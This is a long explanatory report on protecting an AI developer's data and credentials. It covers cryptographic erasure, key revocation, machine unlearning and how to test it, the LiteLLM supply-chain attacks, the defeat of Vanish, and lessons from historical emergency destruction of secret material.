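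Destroying the encryption key protects stolen data only if the thief copied it in encrypted form. Most storage services encrypt their disks and decrypt each file automatically for anyone with permission to open it. An intruder using a stolen employee account therefore gets readable text, as does a stranger who finds a storage container that its owner left open to the public, like the one at 302.ai. The method is most valuable against stolen disks, stolen backup files and intruders who get into the storage but not the key service.

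The developer can use the key service's log to determine which kind of theft took place. If the log contains no request to decrypt a dataset's key during the dwell time, the thief probably has only encrypted data. The developer should also check whether any running program already had the key in memory, since stealing it from there would leave no entry in the log.

### An example with 200 datasets

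Suppose a developer has 200 datasets, each with its own data key, and one master key that encrypts all 200 data keys. The developer stores each encrypted data key next to its dataset, as many systems do, and keeps nightly backups for 30 days, so there are 31 copies of each encrypted data key. The master key has two copies, one in the key service and one in that service's backup.

| | Erase one dataset | Erase all 200 |
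|---|---|---|
| Key to destroy | The dataset's data key | The master key |
| Copies to find | 31 | 2 |
| Datasets still readable | 199 | 0 |
| Main danger | Missing a copy in a backup | Destroying something the developer needs |

Erasing one dataset is harder than erasing everything. If the developer misses one of the 31 copies of the dataset's encrypted key, anyone with permission to use the master key can still read the dataset from the backup containing that copy. Since each backup contains both the data and its encrypted key, removing the key from 30 backups is as much work as removing the data. The developer can avoid this by keeping the 200 encrypted data keys in a small separate store that is excluded from the nightly backups. If that store keeps its own backups for seven days, a dataset becomes unreadable a week after the developer deletes its key, however long the nightly backups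 are kept.

Deleting a dataset's data key is not enough if a thief has already copied the dataset and the encrypted key. Suppose a thief copies all the datasets and their encrypted data keys in March, and the developer deletes one dataset's data key in June. If the thief breaks into the key service in July, he can use the master key to decrypt his copy of that data key and then read the dataset. To prevent this, the developer has to create a new master key, encrypt the other 199 data keys with it, and destroy the old one. This can take seconds, because only a few kilobytes of keys are re-encrypted and the datasets don't change. It also makes the thief's copies of the other 199 datasets unreadable, provided he never obtained their data keys in readable form.

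Key management services can often rotate a master key automatically, but rotation alone does not erase any data. It usually creates a new key version for new data and keeps the old version so that old data stays readable.

A legal hold calls for the same technique. If three of the 200 datasets are evidence in a lawsuit, the developer can transfer their data keys to a new master key. It should test that all three datasets open with the new key before destroying the old one, because a failed transfer can't be fixed afterward.

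It is better to group datasets by deletion date. If the developer divides 200 datasets among twelve master keys, one for each month in which data expires, each key protects about 17. At the end of January, it moves any data under a legal hold or an extension to another key, then destroys the January key. One mistake can then lose it about 17 datasets instead of 200. A key can also protect much less than a whole dataset. SNIA (2024) describes drives that can use a different key for each write command, which lets the owner erase one person's file from a device holding many people's data. The drive does not retain the keys when it loses power, and a separate key manager stores them. A developer could do the same for customer logs, but it would then have millions of keys to back up and destroy on time.

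### Waiting periods in the cloud

Cloud providers deliberately delay the destruction of keys because a customer who deletes the wrong key may lose all the data it protects. Amazon's key management service has long imposed a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. Microsoft's Key Vault has kept deleted keys recoverable for 7 to 90 days, although a customer can allow its administrators to permanently delete them sooner. Deleting the data itself can take longer. Google's standard cloud terms have allowed the company up to 180 days to remove deleted data from its systems. Providers change these limits, so the developer should check the current documentation for each service it uses and record the figures in its retention schedule.

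While a key is waiting for destruction, the service blocks its use, so ordinary programs can no longer read the data. But until the wait is over, an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's account, can cancel the deletion and make the data readable again. If a duty to preserve evidence arises during that time, the developer has to cancel the deletion.

The wait also affects how soon the developer can promise that data will be unrecoverable. If it keeps transcripts for 90 days and then schedules their master key for destruction with a 30-day wait, somebody could still recover them on day 119. To finish by day 90, it would have to give up access on day 60. With a seven-day wait it could keep access until day 83, but it would have less time to notice a mistake or an intruder trying to destroy its data, so using the minimum wait everywhere would be unwise.

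A developer can delete an encrypted data key from its own small store without that wait, which is a good reason to use data keys for routine deletion and destroy master keys only to delete whole groups. A developer that runs its own key hardware can also destroy a master key immediately, and its emergency plan should specify who may order that.

### Vanish, and why its keys survived

Some systems are designed so that keys disappear without anyone deleting them. The best known is *Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009), which was meant to make messages unreadable after a set time, even if an email provider had kept copies and a court later demanded the sender's passwords.

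Vanish encrypted each message with a random key and split the key into shares, by default ten, any seven of which were enough to rebuild it. It scattered the shares over a public file-sharing network of more than a million computers. These computers discarded stored items after about eight hours, so the shares would disappear and the key would be lost.

An attacker could defeat this by joining the network and copying shares before they expired. Geambasu and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 80,000 to 90,000 computers on the network to capture a quarter of all messages, at a cost of about $860,000 a year.

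*Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) showed how to recover more than 99 per cent of Vanish messages for $5,900 a year. Vanish's designers had estimated that recovering about a quarter of them would cost more than 100 times as much.

The attack exploited the copying that protected the network's data from loss. When a computer joined, its neighbours immediately sent it copies of the data they held. They also sent out fresh copies about every 30 minutes in case a computer had left. An attacker's computer could therefore join under a false identity, collect the nearby data within three minutes, and rejoin somewhere else under another identity. The simpler of the two attack programs ran 500 false identities at a time on ten small rented machines and replaced each identity every 150 seconds, which comes to 96,000 identities over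 eight hours. Wolchok and colleagues had calculated that an attacker who kept every identity running instead of replacing it would need more than 60,000 at once.

The designers had also wrongly assumed that the chance of recovering a message rises in proportion to the chance of capturing each share. A modest increase in the chance of capturing each share can let an attacker read far more messages. When seven shares out of ten are needed, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of capturing each share can read only 17 per cent of messages, while one with an 80 per cent chance can read 88 per cent.

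The Vanish team later added defences that it said made this kind of copying about a hundred times harder. Wolchok and colleagues doubted that any public network of this type could provide strong security. A private network would be safer, but its operator would become a trusted party, and Vanish was designed to avoid needing one. An AI developer doesn't need to avoid this, because it already has to trust whoever runs its key service. It can destroy keys on a system it controls instead of relying on strangers' computers to delete them.

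Wolchok and colleagues also worried that people would write more freely, and stop deleting old mail themselves, if they believed the system deleted it for them. The same could happen at a developer that announces automatic deletion of staff chat. Engineers may paste a training recipe into a channel because they expect it to be deleted in 90 days, but an intruder who is already reading the channel will see it well before then.

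### Indexes, summaries and trained models

Destroying a dataset's key has no effect on derived copies encrypted under other keys. A search index is one such copy. Many search programs only hide a deleted document at first and remove its text later, when they reorganise their files. Newer indexes store embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct much of a short passage from its embedding. The developer should therefore encrypt an index under the same data key as its source, or rebuild it at intervals no longer than the source's retention period.

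Summaries are harder to trace because they look like new documents. A program that creates one can record which sources it used and give the summary the earliest of their deletion dates. A weekly report that draws on one source expiring in 30 days and another expiring in a year would expire in 30 days, unless its owner confirms that it reveals nothing sensitive from the first source. People who write summaries by hand won't reliably do this, so searches for distinctive phrases are still necessary.

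A model trained on the data is the hardest derived copy to delete. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and no specific group of them contains a given chat. The model can still sometimes reproduce passages from its training data word for word, especially passages that appeared many times. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can also expose some of the innovations used to create or improve a model. Deleting the design document therefore leaves part of its contents in the model.

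Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining the model from scratch. A common approach trains the model further so that it becomes worse at producing the unwanted text but stays good at everything else. However, a model may stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the information. Researchers have recovered material that unlearning was meant to remove with a little further training on related text, and in some cases just by rounding the weights to fewer digits, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Someone who steals the weights can try these methods for as long as they like.

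Unlearning can still be worthwhile for a model that people use only through the developer's servers, because it makes accidental disclosure less likely. But it doesn't meet the definition of sanitisation, since nobody can show that recovery is infeasible. A developer that has used unlearning should continue to treat the model as a copy of the data and protect its weights accordingly.

The reliable alternative is to go back to a version of the model from before it saw the data and repeat the later training without it. This is practical if the data entered late in training. If a developer adjusted a finished model on customer chats in a two-day run, removing one customer's chats takes about two days of computing. If the chats went into the main training run, removing them could mean repeating months of work. Developers can reduce the retraining by splitting the chats into ten parts and training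 a small add-on to the model for each. Deleting one customer's chats then requires retraining only one add-on, although the ten add-ons together may perform worse than one trained on everything. Leaving hazardous tests out of training takes far less work than trying to remove them later.

### Testing whether deletion worked

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which checks whether the erasure command finished successfully, from validation, which checks whether the sensitive data is beyond recovery. A command can finish successfully without erasing everything, for example when it overwrites the visible part of a solid-state drive but misses its spare cells. Chandramouli and Hibbard don't think it necessary to sample a device's contents after every erasure. In the cloud, however, the most likely failure is that a copy remains somewhere else, which inspecting the erased device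 wouldn't reveal.

The most direct way to test a deletion is to try to recover the data. Somebody who wasn't involved in the deletion takes an expired item and tries to restore it from the snapshots, the old file versions and the oldest remaining backup, using the most powerful administrator account. To test cryptographic erasure, the tester should save a piece of encrypted data, confirm that it can be decrypted while the key still exists, and try again after the key is destroyed. Without the first check, a failed decryption may only mean that the test was faulty. The developer should use harmless sample data so that a successful restore doesn't create another sensitive copy.

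The developer can find copies that nobody thought to restore by planting markers, like the random strings that help to build the inventory. It puts them in harmless records that pass through the same systems as real data, and searches for them after the deletion date. If the deletion program misses 5 per cent of records at random, ten markers have a 40 per cent chance of exposing the fault, and 60 markers have a 95 per cent chance. Failures are often concentrated in one place, so each route the data takes, including chat attachments, meeting transcripts and suppliers, needs its own markers.

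A variation works for trained models. Before training, the developer adds a record with a fixed phrase followed by six random digits, then measures the probability the trained model assigns to each of the million possible endings. If the true digits are among the ten most likely, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 100,000, the model has almost certainly memorised the record. The developer can repeat the test after unlearning. If the true digits still rank near the top, the unlearning has failed. If they have dropped to the middle, it may have worked, but the developer should train a copy of the model a little further on similar records that don't contain the digits, and check whether the digits return to the top.

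The developer should also measure how long deletion takes, from the expiry date to the moment when nobody can recover the last copy. Suppose a transcript expires on day 90. The live copy is deleted on day 91, the search index drops it on day 98, and the last backup containing it expires on day 121. Deletion took 31 days, even though the live copy was gone after one. The slowest store matters more than the average. If nine stores delete the transcript in one day and the tenth takes 200 days, the average is about 21 days, but an intruder has 200 days to find it.

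The developer's own deletion records need the same details as a supplier's deletion certificate, plus the identifier of any destroyed key and the results of these tests. NIST's certificate is meant for physical devices and includes fields for details such as the serial number, which a cloud customer doesn't have. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that if an organisation hasn't tracked its storage from the start, its certificates show that it sanitised certain devices but can't show that it sanitised all of them. This applies equally to the cloud, so the developer should compare the deletion records with the inventory and look for expired data that has no record.

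## Keys and passwords: fewer, shorter-lived and quick to revoke

Unlike a stolen document, a stolen credential works only while some other system accepts it. The developer often controls that system, so it can revoke the credential. How much harm this prevents depends on the kind of credential and on what the thief did before the developer revoked it.

### What revocation can undo

An access token is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests to show it has permission. A signing key is a secret number that a developer uses to mark software as its own, so customers' computers can check the mark before installing the software. An encryption key protects stored data, as the previous section described.

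| Stolen credential | What revoking or replacing it stops | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Further requests with that token | The thief has already read some data, and may have created other accounts or tokens |
| Signing key | New malware with a valid signature, on computers that have received the change | Customers have already installed some malware |
| Encryption key | Reading data encrypted after the change | The thief can still read older encrypted data |

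Access tokens are the easiest to revoke, because usually one system decides whether to accept them. But a thief can create a second token within minutes, and it may keep working after the developer revokes the first. The developer must then search its logs for everything the thief created. Some tokens contain a signed expiry date, so that a service can check them without contacting the system that issued them. That service will accept a revoked token until it expires, unless it also checks a list of revoked tokens.

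To revoke a signing key, the developer has to reach every computer that trusts it, including those whose owners rarely install updates. The developer may also have to re-sign its genuine older releases with a new key.

Replacing an encryption key doesn't protect old data if a thief has the old key. Suppose a thief copies an encrypted backup in March and steals its key in June. If the developer replaces the key in July and re-encrypts its own files, the thief can still read the March copy. Destroying the developer's copies of the old key (cryptographic erasure) wouldn't help either, because the thief would still have one.

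### Forty minutes of malware in LiteLLM

Thieves can use one stolen credential to steal another, as a 2026 attack on users of LiteLLM showed. LiteLLM is an open-source program that companies use to send requests to many AI models. On 24 March, intruders published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site from which programmers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that this happened at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI blocked both versions about 40 minutes later.

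The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords, server login keys, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. It also read environment variables, the settings where programs often keep passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

The intruders, a criminal group known as TeamPCP, had first put malware into Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the build system kept LiteLLM's permanent publishing credentials in environment variables that the scanner could read. They now want to give each stage of the build its own isolated environment.

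The thieves or their customers used some of the stolen credentials to break into other systems. The malicious library led to the theft of Mercor's data, described earlier. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy stage had led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account. The intruders took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the account. SOCRadar also saw a broker offering the campaign's stolen data for sale on Telegram.

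The number of affected organisations became clearer in August. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock had traced stolen files to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK (2026), another security company, counted more than 2,500 organisations but stressed that being on its list didn't prove an organisation had been breached.

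Most of that exposure probably came before the 40 minutes on PyPI. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 95 per cent of the organisations had appeared in the stolen data before 24 March, when the thieves were still collecting through Trivy. All three companies sell security services and benefit from alarming numbers, but SOCRadar based its conclusion on the dates in the records. A company that checked only whether it had installed LiteLLM on 24 March could have missed the theft of its keys.

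### Finding keys and switching them off

The inventory described earlier should have located many credentials, but some are in places that engineers rarely check. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, scanned company systems accidentally left open to the internet, including stores of Docker images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run). The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of the images contained secrets and that 15 per cent of those were still valid. Credentials can also end up in logs. In March LiteLLM (2026) reported a bug, unrelated to the malware, that could copy customers' keys into spending records and monitoring data.

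After finding an exposed key, the developer has to revoke it as well as delete the file. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), somebody at LiteLLM put a file containing an internal tool's master key in a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An intruder used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was exposed.

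The tool held an access token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, so the intruder gained control of all the company's code there. On 21 October he published a malicious version of LiteLLM. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours, the intruder was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models he could reach with them.

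Owners often leave exposed keys active. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes repeated tests of leaked credentials that were valid in 2022. Nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and over 64 per cent a year later. GitGuardian also reports that 77 per cent of valid credentials found in 2025 still worked. If the groups are comparable, 23 per cent of leaked keys stop working within about a year, and that share rises by only 13 percentage points over the next three years. An owner who doesn't revoke a key soon after the leak will probably leave it active for years. GitGuardian found these keys in public code, some of it presumably from abandoned hobby projects, so a well-run AI developer should do better.

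Many keys are no longer needed, and the developer can remove them without replacing them. Most cloud services record when a program last used each key. The developer can disable any key that nobody has used for 90 days, wait two weeks for complaints, and then delete it. The wait gives people a chance to object if a key looks unused only because its task, such as an audit, happens once a year.

### Keys that expire within the hour

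The developer can replace most of the remaining permanent keys with temporary ones. When a job starts, it proves its identity to an issuing service, which checks what the job may do and gives it a key for that task alone. The key expires soon afterwards, so a stolen key stops working even if nobody has noticed the theft.

A key stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, so a 90-day key will work for another 45 days and a one-hour key for another 30 minutes. But malware often takes many keys at once, and the thief may need only one that works. If *n* keys have the same lifetime and independent start dates, the last to expire has on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of its lifetime left.

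| Key lifetime | Average time left on one stolen key | Average time left on the longest-lasting of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 183 days | 332 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 82 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 55 minutes |

Limiting keys to 90 days adds little protection if the developer detects thefts reasonably quickly. Suppose it discovers every theft after 30 days and revokes the key at once. A thief can then use a permanent key for 30 days, a 90-day key for an average of 25 days, and a one-hour key for an average of 30 minutes. The large gain comes from making the lifetime much shorter than the time it takes to notice a theft.

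These figures assume the thief has only a copy of the key. An intruder who controls the machine that requests the keys can request a new one whenever the old one expires. Over 30 days, 720 one-hour keys used in succession would give the intruder the same access as one permanent key. The October malware ran every time Python started on an infected machine, so it could have collected new keys long after PyPI removed the malicious version.

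An intruder can also steal replacement keys if the developer issues them while the old ones still work. According to SOCRadar, Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March after an earlier theft, but not all at once. Aqua later acknowledged that the intruder might have seen the new tokens. TeamPCP used the remaining access to put malware into Trivy on 19 March. A developer should therefore remove the intruder and revoke all the old credentials before issuing new ones.

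The issuing service can limit what an intruder gets by refusing requests from unexpected machines and raising an alarm when a job requests keys it has never needed. It can also tie a key to a chip in one computer so that a copy won't work elsewhere, though malware on that computer can still use the key. The main drawback is reduced reliability. If keys last an hour and the issuing service is down for two, every job that needs a key will stop.

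### Signing keys and shared control

A developer can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. A build program sends the device a fingerprint of the finished software and receives a signature. An intruder who takes over the build program can't copy the key, so the developer doesn't have to update every customer's computer to trust a new one. However, the device will also sign malware if an authorised program sends it the malware's fingerprint.

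LiteLLM acknowledges that in the October attack its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so the intruder didn't need to steal the signing key. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with temporary ones. That leaves no permanent key to steal, but an intruder who controls the pipeline might still obtain a temporary one.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build records for the malicious release listed its source as Berri-AI/litellm. The genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. An automated check of the repository name before release could have rejected the build, provided the intruder couldn't change the check too.

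The developer can require several people to act together to use its most sensitive keys, such as a master key that protects many others. It can split the key into shares, as Vanish did, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line that passes through 7 where *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives the three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can work out the line and find the 7, but one person alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require three people, the computer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which someone with too few shares learns nothing about the key.

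Splitting a key into shares protects against both theft and loss. If any three of a key's five shares can rebuild it, a thief needs three shares, and the developer can lose two without losing the key. If each share has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a key that one person holds. The chance of losing the key falls by the same amount if each share has an independent 5 per cent chance of being lost.

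The chances are not independent if all five people keep their shares in the same password manager. LiteLLM's October release needed one engineer to start it and another to approve it, but the intruder had stolen tokens for both. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes a stricter rule, adopted after March, that allowed only an account tied to a particular office laptop to publish. The team had relaxed this rule the week of the October release so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes.

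Shares also become vulnerable when people combine them, because malware on the computer they use can copy the whole key. Threshold signing avoids this by having each person's device produce part of a signature, so that the key never exists in one place. If a shareholder leaves, giving the others new shares of the same key doesn't cancel the old ones, and three people who kept theirs could still rebuild the key. The developer should therefore replace the key itself unless it can trust shareholders to have destroyed their old shares.

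### Signs that revocation won't work

A credential without a known owner is hard to revoke safely, because nobody knows what will stop working. Hudson Rock found that many of the stolen files contained no company name, email address or server name, so it couldn't tell whom to warn. A developer can keep an inventory that lists each key's owner next to a hash of the randomly generated key, instead of the key itself. If a key turns up in stolen data, the security team can hash it and find its owner within seconds.

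Another warning sign is a team's fear that replacing a key will break something. GitGuardian says that teams leave leaked secrets active because they can't replace them without risking an outage. The usual remedy is to let the old and new keys both work for a short time. The team issues the new key, moves each service to it, and revokes the old key once the logs show that nothing uses it. If 40 services share a key and moving each takes 15 minutes, one engineer needs ten hours to replace it, compared with 15 minutes for a key that only one service uses. The developer should therefore avoid sharing keys between services, even though it will then have more keys to track. It can practise by replacing one important key every month and timing the work.

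The clearest failure is an old key that still works after the team has reported replacing it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found this at a large US technology company whose credentials were in the March archive. The company told him it had replaced them all, but when he tried them, as its rules for outside researchers allowed, almost every one worked. This can happen when someone creates a new key and forgets to disable the old one. A developer can catch the mistake by trying each old key after replacing it, from inside and outside its network, and leaving the task open until every system rejects the key.

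## Planning destruction in an emergency

A developer revokes keys and deletes old data while it still controls its own systems. Emergency destruction is for cases where it could lose that control within minutes, for example if thieves get into a data centre or an administrator turns against the company. Armed forces and embassies were planning for it long before AI companies existed, and official histories record what happened when they had to carry it out.

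### What crews and diplomats failed to destroy

On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces seized the USS Pueblo, a US Navy ship that eavesdropped on radio traffic. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pueblo Scapegoat*, the crew had only fire axes, sledgehammers, two slow shredders and a small incinerator to destroy secret papers and code machines. The captain had bought the incinerator with money from the ship's recreation fund, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)*. Sinking the ship would have taken about two hours and cut the power to the radios.

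The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes US codes and intercepts foreign communications, concluded that perhaps 80 per cent of the documents and 95 per cent of the cryptologic equipment on the USS Pueblo survived the crew's efforts to destroy them (Mobley, 2015, *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo*). The ship had been carrying more than 500 secret documents and pieces of equipment. It had also copied about 8,000 messages from an intelligence broadcast to the fleet, which included a lot of information about Southeast Asia and China, although the ship's mission was to spy on North Korea. The NSA had presumed that the ship had offloaded its expired code keys, but learned from the crew almost a year after the capture that keys from November and December 1967 were still on board (NSA, 1969).

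North Korea also gained information from the crew's memories. Its experts interrogated the ship's technicians, some as many as 20 times, and NSA thought the technicians' explanations saved North Korea three to six months of technical analysis.

The CIA station at the US embassy in Tehran had planned much better than the embassy's other offices. It destroyed most cables after reading them, kept other working papers for three months, and held no more than its staff could destroy in 30 minutes. When militants stormed the embassy on 4 November 1979, the station's machine for shredding and burning papers jammed within minutes, according to *A First Tour Like No Other*, a memoir by one of its officers. The officer and a colleague finished shredding the papers with a small office shredder, about an hour and a half after the militants broke into the building. He left a heap of paper strips in a vault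 that could resist forced entry for 30 minutes, and decided against burning them because he expected the authorities to disperse the mob.

The militants pieced shredded documents together, according to the U.S. State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security*. They also captured whole files from other offices. The political section alone had more than 24 safe drawers of paper, some of it dating from the mid-1950s. The embassy had sent many of its files abroad after an earlier attack in February, but several agencies had returned boxes of them by the summer, when relations seemed to be improving. The militants eventually published more than 65 volumes of embassy documents. Somebody used the old files to list Iranians who had visited the embassy over 25 years, and hundreds of them faced accusations of spying.

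The third case is the closest to an AI developer's situation, because much of the secret material was on computers. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US EP-3E surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes later. The crew left the aircraft after another 26 minutes. The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes how the assessment, which was secret, leaked among the documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden took.

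The investigators mainly blamed a lack of training. Only one of the 24 crew members had taken part in a destruction drill in flight, and eight had no destruction training at all. The squadron's written plan was on board, with a checklist for each person, but nobody consulted it. The crew had a dull hatchet for a tool. They attacked the displays and controls within easy reach, but the more important signal processors inside the equipment survived. Somebody used a metal box of code keys as a hammer until it burst and scattered the keys.

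Poor communication made matters worse. The officer responsible for intercepted communications didn't know that the pilot had decided to land. He or she expected the aircraft to come down in the sea and decided not to throw the material out. One laptop, containing secret signal-analysis software and its source code, was left undamaged in the galley. Another computer hit the floor when someone tried to break it, but when a laboratory later repeated the attempt, the drive wasn't damaged. The mission commander left the aircraft believing that only scraps remained, because he hadn't asked and nobody had told him otherwise.

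The crew also destroyed things they still needed, including the pilots' emergency checklists. They erased a secure radio's frequencies by cutting its power. They could report their landing only because one officer remembered the right frequency.

### Why the codes survived better than the files

The loss of the EP-3's code equipment did little damage. The equipment's designers had assumed that an enemy would capture some of it one day, so they made the secrecy of messages depend on keys that operators normally changed daily. Within 15 hours of the landing, the US had replaced every key that was on board except one for the satellite positioning system. The investigators wanted the same approach for the eavesdropping software, with encryption and rapid overwriting instead of destruction with axes.

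Destroying keys doesn't protect data if an attacker can get the keys some other way. After the Pueblo's capture, NSA judged that the Soviet Union couldn't use the ship's code machines without keys. According to the National Security Archive, it didn't know that a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was supplying them. An AI developer that relies on destroying keys runs the same risk if an insider has already copied one.

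The 30-minute rule in Tehran is useful too, because it ties the amount of material to the time available. Its only flaw was that it left no margin for the machine breaking down. After the hostage crisis began, the State Department told its embassies to cut non-essential secret files to an "absolute operational minimum". For an AI developer that encrypts everything, destruction time depends on the number of keys and copies, and hardly at all on the number of bytes. If a team has ten minutes and needs two to destroy and check each key, the most dangerous material should be encrypted under no more than five keys.

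### The race between copying and destruction

Suppose an intruder copies files at 100 megabits per second, or 12.5 megabytes per second. This is an eighth of the speed in the earlier examples, so it favours the defenders. An alarm sounds 20 minutes after the copying starts, managers take 15 minutes to decide, and destroying the key takes one more minute. The intruder can copy 27 gigabytes in those 36 minutes.

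| Store | Time to copy all of it | Copied in 36 minutes | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MB folder of design notes | 0.16 seconds | All | Nothing |
| 20 GB archive of transcripts | 27 minutes | All | Nothing |
| 1 TB of model weights | 22 hours | 27 GB | 97 per cent |

Only the weights are largely safe, and the first 27 gigabytes of them are of little use without the rest. The intruder would have copied the folder even if the whole response took one second. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) points out that an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code. An emergency plan cannot protect something that small from an intruder who is already reading it.

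The figures are based on the assumption that the intruder gets readable files. If the intruder copied only encrypted data, destroying the key in time would protect all three stores.

Most of the 36 minutes is spent noticing the intrusion and deciding whether to destroy the data, so faster destruction would barely help. Even if managers decided in five minutes instead of fifteen, the intruder would still copy 19.5 of the archive's 20 gigabytes. Limiting the archive's transfer speed would help far more. At 10 megabits per second, the intruder would have only 2.7 gigabytes after 36 minutes. The limit would also slow down researchers who copy files for legitimate work, so it suits archives that people rarely need to copy in bulk.

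The example also assumes that an alarm sounds during the copying. Security companies publish yearly figures on how fast intruders work and how long they go unnoticed. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) found that intruders in the fastest cases the company investigated took 72 minutes to get from first access to exfiltration. That was four times faster than a year earlier, which implies a previous figure of nearly five hours. A developer that noticed such an intruder at once and took another 16 minutes to decide and act would finish almost an hour before exfiltration.

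Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median dwell time, the period before an intrusion is detected, at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. An intruder who copied continuously for 14 days at 100 megabits per second would have 15 terabytes. Real intruders rarely copy continuously, but 14 days is still ample time to take all three stores in the table before anyone considers destroying a key.

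Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant both sell security services, and their figures come from their own investigations, which may not be typical of breaches. The 72-minute figure describes only the fastest cases. The 14-day figure may be too low because it leaves out intruders who were never found.

### When destroying beats disconnecting

Cutting the network connection stops the copying as effectively as destroying the key. The developer can also reverse it, and it preserves evidence. The developer should therefore normally disconnect, and destroy the key only if there is a reason to think disconnection won't be enough.

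A rough test is to compare the additional harm that destruction would prevent with its additional cost. The developer should destroy the material only if:

q × H × (1 − d) > L − D

Here q is the chance that the threat is real, H is the harm if the attacker succeeds, and d is the share of that harm that disconnection alone would prevent. L is the loss caused by destruction, and D is the loss caused by disconnection. The formula assumes that destruction would prevent all the harm, which biases it toward destruction.

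Suppose H is 200 units, destruction causes a loss of 10 because staff must spend days restoring everything from a recovery copy, and disconnection causes a loss of 1. If an intruder is working over the network, disconnection might prevent 95 per cent of the harm. Destruction would then prevent at most another 10 units of harm but add 9 units of loss, so the developer should be 90 per cent sure the threat is real before ordering it. If thieves are carrying servers out of the building, disconnection might prevent only 20 per cent of the harm. Destruction could then prevent another 160 units, so a 6 per cent chance that the threat is real would be enough to justify it.

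Physical seizure is the clearest case for destruction, because someone who has the disks doesn't need the network. Encrypted disks are safe if the keys are elsewhere, but a running server has keys in its memory, and a server running a model has the weights there too. Thieves with a battery might keep it running while they move it. The developer should therefore destroy the keys held on site and cut the power. It can keep copies of the keys at other sites if the thieves can't reach them, so it loses much less than it would by destroying every copy.

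The plan must not allow staff to destroy data during a lawful search. If police arrive with a warrant, erasing the keys could be obstruction. Data centres abroad are a harder case, because a search that is lawful there may look like theft to people in the developer's home country. Lawyers should settle in advance what staff at each site may do.

A malicious administrator may be able to reverse a disconnection. If he controls the system that manages accounts, he can also restore his own access after a colleague has removed it. Destroying a master key in a device that he doesn't administer prevents him from using the key to read any more data, but it doesn't protect data he has already exported.

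Disconnection may also fail without anyone noticing. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the rise in dwell time, the time intruders go undetected, to intruders who hide in edge devices, which connect a company's network to the internet and typically lack the usual monitoring. If an intruder controls the firewall, its screen might show a connection as blocked when it is still open. A developer with servers on site can unplug the network cable, but one that rents cloud servers can't. If traffic continues after it has tried to isolate those servers, it may have to destroy the encryption keys.

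### A plan for an AI developer

No AI developer appears to have published an emergency destruction plan. Developers may have good reasons to keep the details secret, but outsiders can't tell whether any plans exist or would work. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give US developers the option of reaching RAND's highest security level within three years. In her talk, she covers measures such as data centres with no outside network connection but doesn't mention emergency destruction.

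She estimated in 2025 that most leading developers were completing the second of the five levels and moving towards the third. A developer at that stage is probably in more danger from a stolen password than from a raid on its servers, so it should spend more on guarding against stolen passwords. A basic destruction plan is still cheap if the data's encryption keys are already well organised.

The plan starts with a list of what to destroy, ranked by how much harm each item's destruction prevents per minute of work. Time matters because the team may not get to finish. Suppose a box of disks would do 100 units of harm if stolen and takes ten minutes to shred, while two keys each protect material worth 60 units and take a minute apiece to destroy. If thieves interrupt the work after eight minutes, a team that started with the keys has prevented at least 120 units of harm. A team that started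 with the disks has prevented less, depending on how many it shredded.

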